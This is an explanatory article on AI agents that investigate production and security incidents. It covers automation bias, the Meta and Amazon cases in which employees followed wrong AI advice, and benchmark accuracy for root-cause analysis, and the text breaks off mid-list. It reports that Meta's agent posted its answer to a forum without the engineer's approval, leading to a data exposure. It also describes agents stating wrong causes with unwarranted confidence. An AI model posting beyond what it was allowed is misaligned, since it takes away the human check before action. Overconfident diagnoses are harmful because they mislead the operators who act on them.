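# Incident triage by AI agents: how wrong conclusions mislead operators, and what reduces the harm

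## What an AI investigation note is and how operators use it

An AI investigation note is a short written report that an AI agent posts after looking into a fault or a security alarm in a computer system. It usually covers what happened, the likely cause, the evidence for that cause and a suggested next step. The agent is a language model that can run tools such as log searches and choose each search based on the last result. By late 2026, Amazon, Google and Anthropic all sold or used such agents. In most cases a person still reads the note and decides what to do, so a wrong note can lead that person to look in the wrong place, make a harmful change, or close an alarm that deserved attention.

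### The first minutes of an incident

A large online service consists of many programs that call one another. As they run, they produce telemetry: logs (lines of text about events), measurements such as error rates and response times, and traces that follow a single request from program to program. When a measurement crosses a set limit, monitoring software sends an alert to the on-call engineer, the team member whose turn it is to respond, at any hour. Alerts about possible attacks go to analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's security alarms. Both jobs begin with triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real, how serious it is, and who should investigate which part of the system.

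An alert rarely identifies what broke. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, give the example of a payment program whose new release keeps objects in memory without limit. Memory fills up, the program pauses to clear it, payment calls slow down, the checkout program retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further until an alert fires. The engineer sees only the slowness. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on, which here is the release. Restarting the payment program would improve the graphs for a while but leave the fault in place.

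Operators have little time to work this out. *Being On-Call*, Google's chapter on how its reliability engineers work, gives five minutes as a typical response time for user-facing services. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter. Google also warns that stress pushes engineers towards quick, habitual conclusions. If an alert fires for the fourth time in a week, and an outside system caused the first three, engineers will be very tempted to blame that system again without checking.

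### How an agent investigates

At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an availability alarm fired for one of the AI models behind Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. Responses to users were stopping partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent session to work on it. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. A total outage of that length would use up the quarterly downtime allowance of a service with a 99.99% availability target. Somarouthu, a developer on the team, describes the case in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (August 2026).

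Somarouthu divides those minutes into five stages: orient, measure, classify, rule out and publish. Descriptions of similar agents fill in what such stages involve.

Orienting means working out what is failing and since when. The ticket can mislead because whoever wrote it may have included a guess about the cause. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. The agent removes any guess from the ticket, stores it separately as a hypothesis, and rewrites the description so that only symptoms remain. It then searches the logs for the last moment of normal running and the first error, and uses those two times to set the period in which it will look for evidence.

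The candidate explanations come next. For Kiro, a dip in availability might mean a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad deployment (a faulty new version of the software) or just a badly set alarm, and the evidence for each is in a different set of logs. The agent instructions in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) require the agent to plan how to test each hypothesis before collecting evidence, and to check at the end that the causal chain accounts for every alert.

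The agent then runs a query, reads the result and picks the next query. A two-person team at the software company STCLab described its agent in a post for CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software. Their agent has no scripted order of checks. If a program keeps restarting, the agent might look first at the code the program returned when it stopped, then at its logs, then at whether the processor was overloaded.

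How an agent discards causes matters most for whether its note deserves belief. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, illustrates the step with an online shop whose checkout has slowed down at peak hours. Its agent forms three hypotheses:

- Someone changed a configuration setting 20 minutes before the trouble began. The agent reads the change, finds that it affected only how much detail the logs record, and drops the hypothesis.
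- The outside payment gateway is slow. It is, but its slowness began after the checkout's did, so the agent classes it as a symptom.
- The pool of database connections is nearly full. It stands at 94%, the timing matches the onset exactly, and nothing contradicts it. The agent names this as the root cause.

The note correctly rules out two other causes, but its conclusion is weaker than it looks because it rests on those eliminations and on timing. A connection pool also fills up when something else slows the database, since each query then holds its connection for longer, so the full pool may be another symptom. An engineer who enlarged the pool because of this note might fix the problem or might send more work to a database that was already slow.

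Finally, the agent has to stop investigating. Zhao and colleagues say it should stop and hand over to a person when the evidence cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes how an agent with no way to stop keeps running noisy queries and eventually bases its conclusion on fragile cues. Its note may look the same as one backed by solid evidence.

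### The parts of a note

Somarouthu's one-sentence summary of the Kiro diagnosis contains four kinds of statement: streams were stalling silently because of "either a production bug or capacity scaling", customers were affected, the agent had "every competing hypothesis ruled out", and it recommended a next action. A tired reader can test some of these much faster than others.

| Part | In the Kiro note | What it takes to check |
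| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Responses are stalling and customers are affected | Open the query and look at the result |
| Inference | The competing hypotheses are out | Follow each test, then ask what the agent never listed |
| Cause | A production bug or capacity scaling | Find a measurement that would differ between the two |
| Recommendation | A next action | Work out what the action would do if the cause is wrong |

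An engineer can check the observations within moments, such as whether the streams really stalled, because every claim that the Kiro agent posts links to the query that produced it. Checking the inference takes more work, since the engineer has to follow the test behind each elimination. "Every competing hypothesis" can only mean every hypothesis on the agent's list, so the links won't lead the engineer to an explanation that the agent never listed.

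The agent narrowed the cause to two possibilities, which call for different responses. According to Somarouthu, the engineer typed one sentence, either "file the escalation" or "address the production bug". Somarouthu presents this as the proper division of labour, with the agent investigating and a human making the judgment call, and that seems fair. But the engineer had to choose between two causes when the evidence had not settled which was right. A reader who took "ruled out" to mean "solved" could easily have missed that the question was still open.

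Recommendations can fail even when the diagnosis is right. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built an agent that posts notes in an engineering team's chat channel. They tested it on ten faults they planted in a cluster running Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. By their count, the agent named the correct root cause all ten times. In one note, it correctly traced the fault to a packaged program whose version label did not exist, but recommended a command that searches Amazon's package registry, when the package came from a different registry, Docker Hub. In another, it told the engineer to check the connection to a system that appeared nowhere in the evidence. All six engineers they interviewed used the diagnosis to form a first hypothesis but questioned the fixes, and one said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it."

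The ARGUS note and Google Cloud's investigations both put conclusions above observations. The ARGUS note opens with a title and a severity, followed by a plain explanation of the alert, the root cause and the causal story. Next come the evidence (with each item's source labeled), a summary table, numbered fixes and a confidence label. A collapsed section at the bottom shows which sources the agent consulted and how many of its queries failed. Google Cloud's investigations start with a recap, then give hypotheses, then findings. This order suits a reader in a hurry, but the claims that most need checking come before the observations, which are the easiest part to check.

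### "Look here first" and "do this"

An operator can use an investigation note as triage or as an instruction. Suppose a note links a slowdown to a release that went out a few minutes earlier. An engineer who opens the logs for that release is using the note as triage, while one who rolls the release back is using it as an instruction. If the note is wrong, the first engineer loses a few minutes, and the second loses the same time and may also break something by rolling back.

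One engineer in the ARGUS interviews used a note for triage. Once it had named a missing package, the engineer skipped the usual first check and went straight to the Amazon console. Some products separate triage from repair less clearly. In Google Cloud, each hypothesis comes with next steps that may either correct the fault or test the hypothesis. For some faults, the user can press "Generate plan", review the commands that appear, and press "Run" while the diagnosis is still a hypothesis.

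Explain Analyze's *Your Alert Triage Doesn't Need an Autonomous Agent*, a post on a practitioner's blog, gives an illustrative case of an engineer following an agent's wrong note. At 3:14 a.m. the engineer gets an alert that a shop's checkout has been too slow for six minutes. The agent's note links the slowness to a deployment 14 minutes earlier and recommends a rollback to the previous version. The engineer starts the rollback, but nothing improves. The real cause is a process that hung the day before and has held a database transaction open for 18 hours. This stopped the database from clearing out old rows, until the orders table became slow to search. The agent had fetched a list of database sessions that included the idle one responsible, but the engineer never read it because the note already contained an answer. The engineer spent 20 of the 23 minutes from alert to fix pursuing the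 wrong cause.

The agent in that story changed nothing itself, so the rollback would have happened even if its access had been read-only, meaning that it could look at systems but not alter them. Read-only access is the usual safeguard. Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advise, six investigate but cannot change anything, and two can act on their own. AWS likewise limits its agent to writing tickets and support cases. The agent may recommend specific commands, but a human must run them because, AWS says, the most dangerous moment comes "when you're applying a fix under pressure".

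Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting a database, and the gap between its advice and any action gives someone a chance to object. But the engineer can still make destructive changes, so the safeguard depends on how well the engineer checks the agent's advice. It may help even less with security alerts, because an analyst who believes a false all-clear closes the ticket, and the harm comes from inaction.

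Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a success with the same structure. At 10 p.m. a colleague told an on-call engineer that about 44 automated tests had stopped running. The engineer asked Claude, Anthropic's model, about the problem. Claude traced it to a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off) that had been turned on that morning, and reported that it would be safe to turn the flag back off. The engineer asked the colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that errors were back to normal. The account mentions no separate check before the change. If Claude had been wrong, they could have made the wrong change just as quickly.

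LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, advises teams to start with read-only agents and give them more powers only after they have proved accurate in real incidents. It also lists as an advantage that evidence-based findings are harder to dispute than a tired engineer's assertion at 3 a.m., but this becomes a problem when the finding is wrong.

### Automation bias, its two errors, and calibration

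Psychologists named these mistakes long before language models existed, mostly in work on aviation and medicine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. For example, an engineer might read "bad deployment" in a note and dismiss a database graph that suggests another cause. The older definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, emphasizes that people use the automated cue as a shortcut instead of searching for information themselves.

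*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that the bias produces. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as when an engineer rolls back a healthy release because the note recommended it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, as when an analyst closes an alert after an all-clear while an intruder is still inside the network. Errors of omission may be more worrying. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians who accept a machine's guidance tend to stop looking for confirming evidence, reportedly most of all when the machine has advised that a case is normal. Security analysts may not behave the same way, but an all-clear also gives them a reason to stop looking.

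An operator shows automation bias when they follow a wrong note despite available contrary evidence, whether they disregarded that evidence or did not look for it. A bad outcome after a wrong note does not by itself prove this bias, because a careful engineer could check everything available and still go wrong if the telemetry that would have exposed the mistake was never recorded.

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If an agent marks 50 notes as 80% certain, about 40 should be right. If only 25 are, engineers who trust the figure will skip checks they needed to make.

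A confidence label may not measure how likely a diagnosis is to be correct. Senja and colleagues dropped the model's own confidence score from ARGUS because it varied between runs of the same scenario. They replaced it with a rule that combines the share of the agent's queries that succeeded with the number of kinds of background material (written procedures, past incidents, notes on particular systems) used in the investigation. Under this rule, two of their ten test cases get the top label, "Very High", although graders marked the diagnoses only partly correct. Three investigations in which some queries failed get only "High", although graders marked all three diagnoses fully correct. Ten cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but the label measures how smoothly the agent gathered evidence, and an agent can run the wrong queries without any of them failing.

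### Noisy notes and wrong notes

Complaints about investigation notes are often about noise rather than accuracy. A noisy note contains so many weak or irrelevant findings that the useful one is hard to find. Kiro's early agents posted their full step-by-step work into threads that customers could see. Somarouthu says the content was accurate but the experience was noisy. In the ARGUS interviews, four of the six engineers found the notes too dense to take in during an incident, and one routinely scrolled past the opening sections to find the summary.

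Noise in a note mainly wastes time, which the note is meant to save. At STCLab, engineers read a summary in under two minutes, whereas sorting out an alert by hand used to take 15 to 20. A note that took ten minutes to read would lose much of that saving. A wrong note can still be short, clear and pleasant to read, like the two-sentence one in the rollback story.

A note can also be incomplete without being noisy or false. One engineer told Senja and colleagues about a real incident in which the agent correctly reported that the system could not fetch a packaged program. An automatic clean-up rule had deleted the program from Amazon's registry, but the agent had no connection to that part of Amazon's systems, and nothing in its note showed that the explanation was incomplete.

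The distinction matters because shortening a note to reduce noise can make its errors harder to catch. A long note takes more time and effort to check, so a hurried operator is more likely to rely on the headline. Cutting the note down to its headline spares the operator from searching through it, but can also remove the one line that would have revealed the mistake. Kiro's team now puts a single short post in the visible thread and keeps the full details in a separate work log. In the rollback example, a log like that would have included the idle database session, but operators would have had to open the log to see it.

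## Incidents in which people followed a wrong AI analysis

The 3:14 a.m. rollback was an illustration, but two real cases of people following wrong AI advice became public in March 2026, one at Meta and one at Amazon's retail business. In both, the AI tool only gave advice, and an employee caused the damage by following it. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes the other kind of failure, in which the agent made the destructive change itself. As far as the published accounts show, neither the Meta nor the Amazon case began with an alarm, so the advice wasn't strictly an investigation note. But the employee was in much the same position as an on-call engineer who has an AI's conclusion and the power to act on it.

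### An unapproved answer at Meta

The Information first reported the Meta incident, using internal messages and an incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) gives most of the other details. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton compared the agent to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that can act on their own, but said that Meta's version ran in a secure development environment. Only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, but the agent posted it under the original question without the engineer's approval.

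An employee, apparently the one who had asked the question, then followed the wrong advice. For almost two hours, Meta staff could open company and user data they were not authorised to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the exposure at over two hours and adds that a security review followed. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale, and has since resolved it. Neither The Verge nor ITPro reports what the advice was or how Meta discovered the exposure.

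Meta said that "no user data was mishandled". That could be true despite the exposure, since staff may have been able to open the data without misusing it. But the claim is Meta's own, and the press accounts don't explain how the company checked it.

Clayton also told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Clayton is right that the agent did not touch the systems that held the data, but posting on a forum is also an action, and nobody had approved it. The post may have mattered, because the engineer who requested the analysis would otherwise have received it first and might have caught the mistake. The engineer might also have posted the answer without reading it, and The Verge notes that it isn't clear whether the engineer planned to post it anyway.

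Clayton put the responsibility on the engineer who acted, saying the incident would not have happened if they had "known better, or did other checks". According to Clayton, a footer on the post disclosed that the answer came from a bot, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. So the usual remedy, labelling AI output, was already in place and didn't prevent the harm. A standard footer appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help readers decide which ones to check.

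Without seeing the advice, it is hard to know what would have exposed the error. The harm was that the wrong people could open the data after the employee acted. If the answer had listed who would gain access from the recommended step, the employee might have noticed the problem before taking it. But an agent that misunderstood Meta's permissions could have got that list wrong too. Testing the step on dummy data and checking who could open it would have been more reliable.

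Clayton pointed out that a human could have posted the same bad advice. The Verge agrees but adds that a human might have tested the answer further, or thought harder, before sharing it. Both points seem right. Engineers give each other bad advice, but an unsure engineer can say so or leave the question for someone else, and colleagues learn whose answers to trust. The reader of the agent's post had fewer of these cues.

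Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach" and needed only a human to trust its output. Limiting the agent to read-only access would not have protected against this, because the same advice could still have led to the same exposure.

### Advice from an outdated wiki at Amazon

The Amazon case is harder to reconstruct because much of the public information comes from a dispute between the company and the press. Amazon's shopping website and app had several outages over about a week in early March. The company's retail technology teams discussed them at a weekly operations meeting on Tuesday 10 March.

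The Financial Times obtained internal briefs and emails about the meeting, and *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises its reporting. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault affected a lot at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. According to Tom's Hardware, the note also mentioned generative AI tools "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wanted senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

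Amazon published a rebuttal saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI and said that the incidents did not involve AWS. GeekWire reported that AWS had its own dispute with the Financial Times over outages and AI coding tools. Amazon also said that the newspaper had already corrected some of its first claims.

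Someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes from the briefing document before the meeting. Nolan credits that finding to CNBC, while Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, credits it to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. The reports don't establish whether Amazon was hiding a problem or correcting a mistake in a draft.

Amazon's statement omits what the engineer asked, what the tool recommended, what the engineer then did, and how anyone traced the trouble to the wiki. About its response, Amazon said only that it had "addressed the issue and updated internal guidance".

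Amazon also didn't say which outage the advice contributed to. According to the headline on Roytburg's article, the advice caused the website's crashes in general, which goes further than Amazon's statement. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes two outages with different causes. The table combines NDTV's figures with Roytburg's description of the longer outage.

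| | 2 March | 5 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What shoppers saw | Wrong delivery times at checkout | About six hours without checkout, prices or account information |
| Reported loss | 120,000 orders | 6.3 million orders |
| Reported cause | Amazon's AI assistant Q, in part | A change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process |

The incident involving the wiki advice was probably the outage of 2 March, because Amazon says only one incident involved AI, and Q contributed to that outage according to reports of the documents. This is an inference from two accounts that conflict on other points, and NDTV doesn't mention the wiki. Amazon blamed the second, longer outage on a software deployment. It lost about 50 times as many orders in that outage as in the first, but its statement doesn't link the loss to an engineer who trusted an AI tool.

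Amazon also said that the cause of the AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". Last Week in AWS, a commentary site on Amazon's cloud business, mocked this explanation because Amazon conceded in the same statement that the engineer was following an AI tool's advice.

Amazon is partly right. The outage required an out-of-date wiki page, a tool that drew advice from it, an engineer who followed the advice, and systems that let one mistake spread. Amazon names the last as the cause. That reasonably explains why the outage was so large, and limiting how far one change can spread would help no matter who suggested the change. But Amazon's explanation doesn't cover why the engineer made the mistake, and an error of commission will always look like user error if the investigation starts when the user acted.

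Amazon's reported response also focused more on changes than on advice. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporarily stricter rules for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, with extra approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two people to review their work before changing code. A second reviewer could catch a bad change whether it came from a person or an AI tool, but two reviewers who consult the same outdated wiki might both approve it.

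### How an old page becomes new advice

Outdated documentation misled engineers long before AI tools existed. A wiki page can be correct when someone writes it and become wrong when the system changes. An engineer who opens the page might notice that it was last edited three years ago, that it mentions a program the team has since retired, or that a colleague has left a comment warning against using the page.

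When an AI tool reads the page and writes an answer, those clues can disappear, because the answer is newly written and fits the engineer's exact question. Amazon's word "inferred" also suggests that the tool may have derived the advice itself from an old description of a system. In that case, an engineer who opened the page would not have found the bad advice there.

A link to the page with the date of its last edit would have been a simple warning. The tool could also have separated what it had read from what it had measured, because "the wiki describes the setting this way" and "the setting has this value now" warrant different amounts of trust. The strongest check would have been to query the live system for whichever fact the advice depended on. The tool could have done all of this without detecting that the page was wrong.

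Some confidence labels could make the problem worse. Under the ARGUS rule, an outdated written procedure would raise the score as much as a current one.

A human adviser could easily have made Amazon's mistake by reading the same wiki. Someone who had worked on the system for years might have known the page was obsolete. A new colleague probably wouldn't have, but might have said "according to the wiki", and the engineer would then have known what to check.

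AI tools can also add to bad documentation. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London on 17 March 2026, Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude reliable at Anthropic, describes using Claude to draft reports after incidents. The drafts are readable and convincing, but Claude settles too quickly on a single root cause and lacks the history of the system. Palcuie says that when such reports spread through a company unreviewed, "there's a loss of truth", and that if they are then given to Claude as source material, the errors feed back into its work. The team tells Claude to leave a to-do item for a human wherever it is uncertain, and a report isn't official until people have resolved every item. That should catch the doubts Claude flags, but a human reviewer would still have to catch any wrong cause it states without doubt.

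### A broken cache that looked like a shortage of servers

The same talk includes a wrong diagnosis that did not come from a bad document. Claude had accurate data and misread what caused what.

The example depends on how a language model generates text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on calculations about all the earlier ones. The results don't change, so the servers save them in a KV cache. Without it, Palcuie explains, a server producing the thousandth token would have processed the first one a thousand times. The cache can take up gigabytes and is easy to break. When it fails, the servers have to process many prompts again from the beginning, and nobody has set aside the computing power for that.

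On a graph of such an incident, requests roughly double when errors appear, and then both fall together. "Every single time" Palcuie asked about this graph, Claude answered that request volume had increased, that this was a capacity problem, and that the service needed more servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times.

Claude's answer was partly right, since the load had increased and the servers couldn't handle it. But the root cause was the broken cache, which had created the extra load that led to the errors. Adding servers might have eased the errors while leaving the cache broken.

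A surge of customers and a broken cache can both produce the two lines on the graph, so a reader could not have found the mistake from the graph alone. One measurement that would help distinguish them is the share of work that the servers can reuse from the cache, which would collapse if the cache broke but could hold steady during a surge. Another is the number of customer requests entering the system. The reader could have caught the error if the note had included either figure or listed the cache as a cause that the agent had not checked.

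Palcuie does not report that anyone acted on the diagnosis. Palcuie had seen this kind of outage too often to accept it, but warned that a new team member would "immediately be swayed" and start treating the outage as a capacity problem. That is a prediction, so the case is evidence of a repeated wrong diagnosis, not of harm from one. It does suggest that whether a wrong note does damage can depend on the reader's experience. Experience would offer less protection if, as Palcuie fears, engineers who lean on AI stop acquiring it.

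Palcuie says that engineers also struggle every day to tell correlation from cause, and that when they see two lines on a graph move together, they blame the latest release. People and Claude may differ in how they respond to correction. If Palcuie wrote the lesson into Claude's instruction file, Claude would handle the broken cache properly but still confuse correlation with cause in "the other 99 situations". In the QCon London programme, Palcuie wrote that the model "sometimes feels like an overconfident junior", but a junior engineer who had been corrected seven times would probably start to doubt other correlations too.

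### What case reports leave out

These cases show that people sometimes cause serious incidents by following wrong AI advice, even at companies with plenty of engineering talent. They don't show how often this happens, because neither Meta nor Amazon said in its public response how many times its engineers followed an AI tool's advice in the same period. Without that figure, it is hard to judge whether the tools are safe enough to use, since one serious incident in a hundred uses would be a reason to switch a tool off, but one in a million might well be better than asking a colleague.

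The publicly known cases are also unrepresentative. The Information learned of the Meta incident from internal documents, and Amazon described the wiki advice only while disputing a newspaper report that also drew on internal documents. Without those leaks, both incidents might have stayed private. Smaller failures are even less likely to become public, since an engineer who loses 20 minutes to a wrong diagnosis and then fixes the problem has little reason to write about it. Even a company's internal records may omit the AI tool's role if the final report lists only a bad change as the cause.

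Errors of omission are especially likely to go unnoticed. The Meta and Amazon incidents were both errors of commission in which a system visibly misbehaved. When an analyst wrongly closes an alert because an AI gave the all-clear, nothing visible happens. Even if an intruder turns up months later, the error is discovered only if someone finds the old alert, reopens the note and recognises that it was wrong. The absence of false all-clears from the two public cases is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare.

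Readers also cannot tell from a case report what would have happened without the AI tool. The Amazon engineer might have read the same wiki and made the same change. At Meta, a colleague might have given the right answer, the same wrong answer, or no answer.

Palcuie also describes an incident in which the AI's analysis was right and prevented a likely human mistake. On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning server errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to look into them. Claude found a bug in the code that handles images, then noticed that about 200 accounts were all sending requests with exactly 22 images. It traced them to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts that had been created in the same period with the same email template. Most of the batch had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud and said to stop looking at the errors. Palcuie says that, without Claude,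 the natural step would have been to record a bug for another team and leave the fraud specialists to their holiday. That human misdiagnosis would probably never have appeared in a list of incidents.

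## How often agents name the wrong cause in tests

Benchmarks can measure how often AI agents are right or wrong, which the case reports don't show. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, so researchers can give several agents the same incidents and compare their error rates. On the main public benchmarks of 2026, general-purpose agents running strong models scored roughly 45% to 57%, but the meaning of those scores depends on which answers the researchers accepted as correct.

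### How researchers build and score a benchmark

Researchers can only mark an agent's answer if they know what caused the incident, so they often cause it themselves. They run a copy of an online service, break one part (by overloading a processor or blocking a network connection, for example), and give the agent the saved telemetry without the answer. Other benchmarks use real incidents and take the cause from the report that engineers wrote afterwards. Planted faults make the right answer more certain, but Zhao and colleagues point out that such tests only compare the accuracy of different agents. The tests don't establish how an agent would behave when a failure arises by itself.

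Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), which many later studies reuse, contains 335 failures from three business systems and more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. A complete answer can include the component that failed first, the time the failure began and the reason, such as an overloaded processor. According to a summary on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, an answer gets one point if every element is right and zero otherwise.

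The first published scores were low. In January 2025, Microsoft's agent got 11.34% of the cases completely right with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.96% with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a score that also counts partly correct answers, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, with 17.91% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 17.31%.

The score that matters depends on how the operator uses the note. In the earlier payment example, an agent that named only the payment program would have sent the engineer to the right place, but the engineer might have just restarted the program and left the faulty release running.

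Some benchmarks also mark the causal chain, the steps by which the fault led to the symptoms. *DataTrace* (2026) describes one of these, OpenRCA 2.0. In tests on it, a large share of correct answers named the right cause without evidence to support it. In a similar check on coding agents, 0.5% to 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model, reached a working fix through a chaotic or unverified process. A lucky guess does no harm during that incident, but it may lead the engineer to trust an agent that was guessing.

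Scoring against the official answers can also be unfair to the agent. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, a critique from a company in the same business, argues that the telemetry for some OpenRCA cases doesn't contain enough evidence to identify the official cause, so an agent could only get those cases right by guessing.

### Scores of current models

*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents that had no special preparation for incidents. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, scored 44.9% on OpenRCA and 57.4% on RCAEval, another public benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored about 46% on both. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 26% and 28%, and DeepSeek-V4 scored about 20% on both. The best OpenRCA score in the paper is about four times the best from January 2025.

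RCA-Agent, which Microsoft designed for OpenRCA, did worse than Codex when both used GPT-5.5. RCA-Agent scored 31.8% on OpenRCA but 1.9% on RCAEval, so a decent result on one set of systems was a poor guide to results on another. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) make a related point in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, that averaging a benchmark over several applications hides which ones a method leads on. A team choosing an agent mostly cares about how it performs on the team's own system.

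In May 2026, IBM and the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched *ITBench-AA*, a benchmark that also deducts points for blaming too many components. It consists of 59 Kubernetes incidents. In each, the agent searches a saved snapshot of the system and submits a list of the components responsible. In one public example, customers can't reach a service's front end. The agent has to use the alerts to find when the failure occurred, use traces and logs to narrow the problem to front-end traffic, and then find the network policy that blocks the front end.

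An answer scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct, so listing one true cause and one component that wasn't a cause scores 0.5. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% and GPT-5.5 had 46%. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol is first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The newer GPT-6 Astra took the fewest steps per incident, about 13, but isn't in the top three.

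GPT-5.6 Sol's 56.2% is an average score that gives partial credit for answers that include innocent components, so it isn't the share of incidents the agent diagnosed correctly. If every incident has one true cause, an agent that always finds it but adds one innocent component scores 50%, and so does an agent that is exactly right in half the incidents and completely wrong in the rest. An engineer working with the first agent would waste a little time on every incident, while one working with the second would start in the wrong place half the time. Since no answer can score more than 1, GPT-5.6 Sol must have named all the true causes in at least 56% of its attempts, and possibly in many more.

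Longer investigations didn't produce better answers. In the May results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 steps, compared with 31 for GPT-5.5, and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis says models that investigate too much tend to add symptoms to their lists or name the mechanism the testers used to plant the fault. Marking down the second kind of answer seems a little harsh, since the agent has traced the fault further back than the testers wanted, but a real system would have no such mechanism to find.

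Scores also depend heavily on the incidents. GPT-6 Astra got all 108 trials right on Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, a test by a vendor.

Huang and colleagues think the agents mostly lack knowledge of the particular system. In one of their test runs, the agent had to explain a slowdown at around 02:15. It found the right period, then blamed a network-error counter on one machine because that counter had jumped the most, although it is always erratic when the system is busy. The true cause was an overloaded processor in a different part of the system, where the change was small in absolute terms but started from almost nothing. A newcomer to the team, or an operator who read the agent's note and saw a large jump on the graph, could easily make the same mistake.

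Huang and colleagues also describe an experienced engineer at a large cloud provider who made the same mistake while investigating a slowdown. Active database sessions had fallen from 391 to 52, so the engineer blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. The actual cause was a program whose processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%. The engineer noted that session counts are unreliable on that system, and quickly solved a similar incident six days later.

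Their remedy is to let the agent keep such lessons from past diagnoses, which raised average accuracy across the four models from 36.1% to 59.0%. They were testing their own design, but the size of the gain supports their view that missing local knowledge explains many of the errors.

### How the reasoning goes wrong

An agent may score low because it reasoned badly or because it failed to find the right data in gigabytes of logs. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They extracted the unusual events from the telemetry in advance and gave the models a list of alerts and access to a map of how the system's parts connect. The models then had to propose three possible causes, each with a component, a type of fault and the path by which it spread.

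Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 such tests on two systems: MicroSS, with 24 parts, and Online Boutique, a demonstration shop with 60. They used six open models that a company could run on its own machines. None was among the strongest models available, so the percentages say little about the best agents of late 2026. The study is more useful for comparing the ways of scoring an answer. These are the results for the first-ranked cause when two of the models could choose each search in light of the last result:

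| | Qwen 3 (32B), MicroSS | Llama 3.3, MicroSS | Qwen 3 (32B), Online Boutique | Llama 3.3, Online Boutique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right component | 35% | 36% | 10% | 4% |
| Right type of fault | 41% | 42% | 10% | 5% |
| Both right | 29% | 27% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Path exists in the system | 11% | 62% | 20% | 54% |

For the last row, Riddell and colleagues checked only whether the proposed path was a real route through the system, which doesn't establish that the trouble spread that way. On Online Boutique, Llama 3.3 proposed a real route 54% of the time but named the right component and fault only 0.3% of the time. An engineer who compared those answers with a diagram of the system would often have found that every connection existed, so a believable causal story is poor evidence that the cause is right.

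More data didn't always help. When Riddell and colleagues withheld measurements, the models got worse at finding the faulty component, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points, but withholding traces often improved accuracy. When the models had traces, they focused on which program had called which and overlooked other connections, such as programs running on the same machine.

They then sorted the models' mistakes into 16 types. Some can occur in any kind of reasoning, such as inventing evidence, claiming that a later event caused an earlier one, or contradicting an earlier statement. Others are specific to diagnosis, such as misreading a measurement or blaming the component that reports a symptom instead of the one that caused it. The rest are mistakes in how the model runs the investigation, such as treating an imagined search result as real. GPT-5 labelled the mistakes in 3,073 investigations,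 and two of the researchers checked a sample of 30. The average investigation contained about five of these types.

Four types went with wrong answers most clearly:

- **Anchoring:** the model settles on one cause early and neglects the alternatives.
- **Stalling:** it repeats its plans or arguments without making progress.
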